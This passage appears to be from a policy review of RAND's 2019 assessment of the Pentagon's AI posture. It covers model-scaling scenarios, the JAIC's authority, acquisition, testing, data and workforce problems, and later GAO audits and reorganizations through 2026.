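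Price and colleagues identified two kinds of improvement that could have a large effect. One is better training data, which developers can get by generating synthetic examples or removing poor ones from existing data. The other is a design that learns more from the same data, either because it needs less computation than a transformer or because each training step achieves more. Numerical analysts similarly calculate total work as the work per step multiplied by the number of steps. A standard transformer compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work of making these comparisons.

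The team derived three scenarios from these channels. If developers run out of useful data, building larger models is no longer worthwhile, and small, specialized systems dominate the market. If synthetic data make up for the shortage but new algorithms cannot use them efficiently, work on large models continues, though small ones still dominate. If both data and algorithms improve, ever-larger models remain important and may become much more useful.

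A model's size affects where the military can run it. A small model might fit on a vehicle or drone and keep working without a link to a data center, which would ease the shortage of resources that made operational AI hard in 2019. Defense One's *Is ‘Big AI’ beating 'small AI'* (2024) described an argument that the race to build huge models was crowding out research on small ones.

### Progress since the survey

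Small models have improved quickly. Scientific American reported that the AI Index, an annual review of the field, found in 2025 that recent models matched models 100 times larger from two years earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold each year.

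Large models have kept improving too, which fits the third scenario best. But the scenarios are hard to tell apart from outside. Small systems dominate in two of them, which could mean either that people use them most often or that they are the most capable. Much of the work in 2026 could go to cheap small models while the hardest tasks still go to large ones.

Researchers have to vary one possible cause at a time to find out which channel raised a benchmark score, or whether the developer simply used more computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years and trained small models on each combination. At the largest training budget, better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

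This is good evidence for only part of the data channel. The experiment mostly measured better collection and filtering of web text and did not test synthetic data, which Price and colleagues considered a key driver. The models were also tiny by current standards. Data quality may matter less for large models, and many design improvements matter mainly because they make large training runs possible.

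Others have reached similar conclusions with similar reservations. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explained most of the gains, but saw signs that new designs and training methods were starting to contribute more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guessed that better software and data together cut the training computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho also noted that some designs help more as models grow. In one comparison, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when both were trained with little computation, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much.

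Reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains of the past two years, complicates the comparison further. It belongs to both channels because the model generates its own attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Millidge noted that it began to work for language models partly because better training data had made them good enough to succeed sometimes.

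## Interviews and case studies on the department's readiness

In their 2019 study, Tarraf and colleagues judged DoD's posture in AI to be "significantly challenged" on every dimension they examined. They based this judgment mostly on 102 interviews: 59 in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. They also wrote six historical case studies and analyzed DoD's AI spending. The spending analysis is in a non-public annex, so outsiders cannot check whether spending matched the strategy.

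The six dimensions were organization, advancement, adoption, innovation, data and talent. Organization covers strategy, authority and money. Advancement means research and testing, and adoption means buying, fielding and maintaining systems. Innovation covers DoD's own culture and how it brings in outside ideas. Only the data dimension is specific to AI, which fits the congressional staffers' request for a reusable method.

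The interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers took notes instead of recording, and promised not to quote anyone or attribute remarks. This probably made officials more candid, but readers can't tell whether a complaint came from a general or a laboratory scientist. The report also usually credits opinions to "some" interviewees without giving a number. The team then sorted several hundred pages of notes by topic. One person did the detailed sorting for each dimension, which kept the categories consistent, but nobody repeated the work as a check.

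The team acknowledged that access also shaped its sample. Interviews outside DoD were much harder to get, and the team would have liked to reach more companies, including defense contractors. It did not interview the national laboratories or the intelligence agencies, though it did interview an organization that funds research for those agencies. The only combatant command it interviewed was Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The evidence is therefore probably better on headquarters and laboratories than on the people who would use AI in combat.

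### The drone buildup and measurable goals

RAND colleagues suggested topics for the case studies, and the team picked six that together touched on every dimension. The topics were DoD's history with AI, its software development, its cyber workforce, the high-technology "offset strategy" of the late Cold War, the spread of drones, and Big Safari, an Air Force office that quickly modifies reconnaissance aircraft.

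The team drew on history in its case study of drones. Before 2001, drone programs had repeatedly failed because of poor test results or a lack of money or clear use. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq gave drones a clear use, and the American inventory grew from 167 in 2002 to more than 7,000 in 2011. In 2008 DoD set up a task force to get more surveillance to the troops. It helped raise the number of continuous patrols by Predator and Reaper drones from 33 to 65.

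The team concluded that clear, measurable goals had probably helped. DoD could track its progress by counting patrols, whereas "scaling AI" has no comparable unit. But the task force also had the urgency of two wars and had spent $12 billion by 2013, so this case doesn't show how much the clear goals helped apart from urgency and money.

An episode in the AI case study supports the point better. In 1971, DoD's research agency began funding the development of speech recognition systems. When researchers demonstrated three of them in 1976, they and the agency disagreed about whether the systems had met the goal, because nobody had fully specified the test at the start.

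### The JAIC's authority

The JAIC had little power to spread AI through the department. Other offices had to coordinate their larger projects with it, but it could not direct their spending or stop a project that conflicted with DoD's strategy. It could keep a list of projects, but this was difficult because DoD had no agreed way to decide what counted as AI.

Interviewees disagreed about what the JAIC was for. Some saw it as a store of good practice, others as a center for a few technical jobs such as writing testing standards, and others as a future agency reporting to the secretary or deputy secretary. Tarraf and colleagues thought the disagreement arose because DoD's leaders had not settled what they wanted the center to be, not because it had been poorly publicized.

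In its 2018 strategy, DoD promised to transform every function of the department, but the strategy included no baseline measurements or metrics for progress. The published Army and Air Force plans lacked them too, and their priorities differed. The Army's plan concentrated on combat, while the Air Force's concentrated on data and infrastructure. One of the two leaders of the Air Force's AI team was a captain, a fairly junior officer, which the researchers took as a sign that the service was not seriously trying to centralize.

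The first of the four strategic recommendations was to match authority and resources to the mission, and the team offered two ways to do it. Under the first, the JAIC would gain power over the services' AI budgets and workforce. Under the second, each service would have its own central AI organization, and the JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each. Either way, the director would make the case to DoD's top management forum at least once a year, so that the deputy secretary could order changes.

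The argument for centralizing came mainly from industry. Companies that had spread AI successfully usually began with a core team, long-term funding and support from senior leaders, then decentralized the work later. The researchers expected the JAIC's role to change in the same way, but only after ten years or more.

They had doubts about the first option, however. Congress had recently moved power over purchasing back to the services, so this option would probably need new legislation to reverse that. They also admitted that DoD may resemble a conglomerate of independent businesses more than a single company. As a fallback, the JAIC could simply set policy and standards, which they thought necessary but probably not enough for rapid progress.

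The first option would have given more power to the JAIC, which sponsored the study. Breaking Defense cautioned readers about the JAIC's role and added that RAND is "not known for challenging the fundamental premises" of DoD's questions. The team did criticize the JAIC for having no five-year plan and no objective precise enough to build one on, and it offered an option that left the services in control. The evidence for centralizing is a bigger weakness. The report repeatedly cites one industry interviewee's remark that decentralizing too early would probably have done harm, but a company's experience may not carry over to DoD.

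Four tactical recommendations concerned planning. The JAIC and the services' AI organizations would each write a five-year plan with baselines and metrics. The JAIC would also lead regular reviews of AI spending across DoD and hold a workshop where technical staff could compare results, including failures.

The team recommended that the JAIC's first plan center on enterprise AI. They conceded that this was less exciting than AI for combat, but argued that the technology was ready and that the work would force DoD to fix its data and habits before it tried anything harder. One-year goals in the plan would produce early results to show leaders.

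### Reception and reorganization

DoD accepted much of the criticism. Dana Deasy, its chief information officer and the JAIC director's boss, called the study a "thorough and thoughtful critique", according to MeriTalk. A JAIC spokesman said DoD and Congress had already reached some of the same conclusions and were taking incremental steps. Later changes that resemble the recommendations may therefore not have resulted from the study.

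Some of the coverage was inaccurate. C4ISRNET reported that the Pentagon had no coherent strategy for AI, but the team had complained that nobody could measure progress under the existing strategy. Breaking Defense treated $15 million as the report's only figure for AI spending, but it was the threshold for coordinating a project with the JAIC.

The JAIC's director was DoD's senior official for AI but could give the services only guidance. In 2022 DoD folded the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to the deputy secretary. This put AI closer to the top of the department, as the team had wanted. In 2025, however, DoD moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work, while a senior CDAO official said it let the office move faster, according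 to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

In February 2026, GAO found that the under secretary, Emil Michael, had little guarantee that research the services fund themselves matches his priorities (Bloomberg Law, *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog*, 2026). The audit covered research in general, but the CDAO now answers to an official whose authority is limited in much the same way as the JAIC's was in 2019.

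DoD has done more work on its strategy documents. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that the department include "all characteristics of a comprehensive strategy" in future AI plans. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after the CDAO issued a new strategy in November 2023. DoD issued another strategy, which prioritizes speed, in January 2026.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that DoD had counted 378 uses of AI by February. The inventory is a start on the accounting that the RAND team wanted, but it doesn't show whether any of the uses saves money or helps a commander. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that DoD hasn't yet acted on some important ones.

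The same audit points to a weakness in the second option. DoD has a council for "Responsible AI", its term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because CDAO officials had other priorities, and it still had no charter. Officials from four parts of DoD said that working together would have helped to solve problems they ran into during those months. RAND proposed a different council, made up of service leaders, but it could lapse in the same way if nobody had to attend or act on its decisions.

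### Buying and testing AI

At first the team treated advancement and adoption separately, following DoD's usual sequence of developing a system, buying it and then maintaining it. They merged the two because a model in service may need retraining every few days or even hours, which means development never really ends.

DoD's buying procedures dated from the Cold War and suited hardware. One interviewee said that even "rapid" acquisition could take two years. A new procedure for software, in which developers deliver a basic version and then improve it in cycles, looked like the best fit for AI, but DoD had not yet shown that it worked for that purpose.

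Developers and users also had few ways to reach each other, and research organizations mostly exchanged information through personal contacts. Tarraf and colleagues recommended formal links, such as focus groups of finance or health staff for enterprise AI and an experimental unit in each service to test prototypes for the field.

The second strategic recommendation was to advance the science and practice of testing AI, with the JAIC coordinating the work across DoD, industry and universities. To support it, the team wanted every AI project to include a budget for testing, so that developers would consider testing from the start. The budget requirement is one of the most practical of the eleven recommendations because DoD could apply it without reorganizing. However, the team had found that good testing methods often did not exist, which limits what a testing budget can achieve.

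In March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the software procedure the preferred route for software in both business and weapon systems. That removes some of the mismatch, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports other problems, based on a review of 13 purchases at DoD and three other agencies. Some officials had trouble finding technical experts to judge contractors' proposals, and officials found AI costs hard to understand, according to GAO's summary. The agencies did not regularly collect lessons from one purchase to use in the next, but all four agreed to do so.

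Oversight of individual projects is also uneven. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO asked ten parts of DoD about one AI project each. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched DoD's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten selected projects cannot represent all 378, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because people in industry had suggested continuous monitoring in 2019 as the substitute for full testing.

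### Data

Some of the data that DoD needed for AI did not exist. Its older software was designed to save storage space and kept only what people needed at the time, often as totals or averages. For instance, a maintenance program that stored only the average engine temperature for each flight would have lost the brief spikes that a model might use to predict a failure.

Where records existed, their owners often withheld them because they worried about security, or because the data gave them influence or protected their work from scrutiny. Interviewees said that getting access frequently took most of a year, and understanding the data could take another six months. Different systems could also give different values for the same fact, so leaders had learned to distrust the figures they saw.

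Tarraf and colleagues illustrate the problem of unexplained records with an Army database that lists the number of tanks at a facility. That number might include only working tanks, only those assigned to one unit, or every tank on the site, including broken ones. If a site had 40 tanks but only 25 worked, a model trained on the figure 40 could produce a plan that relies on 15 broken tanks, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

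It was also often unclear who owned DoD data after a contractor had processed it. This could leave DoD tied to that contractor or unable to combine the data with anyone else's. Data had been a main obstacle for both Project Maven and the JAIC's work on predicting when equipment would need maintenance. This evidence is stronger than general complaints because it comes from people who had tried to build AI systems.

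The third strategic recommendation was to treat data as a critical resource by collecting more of it, preparing it properly and sharing it while keeping it secure. The team also suggested that DoD's chief data officer release some data sets, which need not concern critical missions, to outside researchers, who tend to work on problems for which they have data.

DoD adopted a similar principle in May 2021, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks told the department to share data as widely as possible and list it in a common catalog. The Georgetown report on decision support found that practice has been slower to change.

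### Talent

DoD could not say how many AI specialists it had. It had no job category for them, so they worked under titles such as operations researcher, program analyst, scientist or engineer. Interviewees disagreed about what skills the work required, and some spoke of AI, software and cyber specialists as if they were interchangeable. The research laboratories knew what kind of people they needed, while personnel officials were less likely to see any urgency.

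Creating a category would take time. The team's cyber case study found that DoD and other agencies had taken years to agree on how to classify cyber workers, and that each service still classified them differently.

DoD also struggled to compete for specialists because companies paid more and hired faster. People in industry said AI workers changed jobs every two to four years, whereas DoD careers were long and followed set paths. Many interviewees still thought the department could attract people with its mission and its unusual technical problems.

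The fourth strategic recommendation was therefore "permeability", which would let specialists move easily between active duty, the reserves, civilian posts in DoD and outside jobs. This seems more realistic than trying to keep specialists for a whole career, but DoD would need enough permanent staff to maintain a system after its designers left. Tarraf and colleagues also called for more openness, because the mission does little to attract employees if they cannot talk about their part in it.

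The problem of definition persisted after 2019. According to FEDweek, a later GAO audit found that DoD had identified some of the occupations that do AI work but had not made anyone responsible for defining and identifying the whole AI workforce. In October 2026, GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staffing needs of its responsible AI work, where most authorized posts had been empty in February.

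RAND has since looked at training non-specialists in AI. A report covered in the Air Force Times article *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* proposed short courses in AI, data and cyber operations for Air Force and Space Force officers, who could accumulate certificates. The researchers recommended starting with pilot programs because few people had assessed such certificates in military or government organizations. They also suggested considering the certificates in promotions and assignments.
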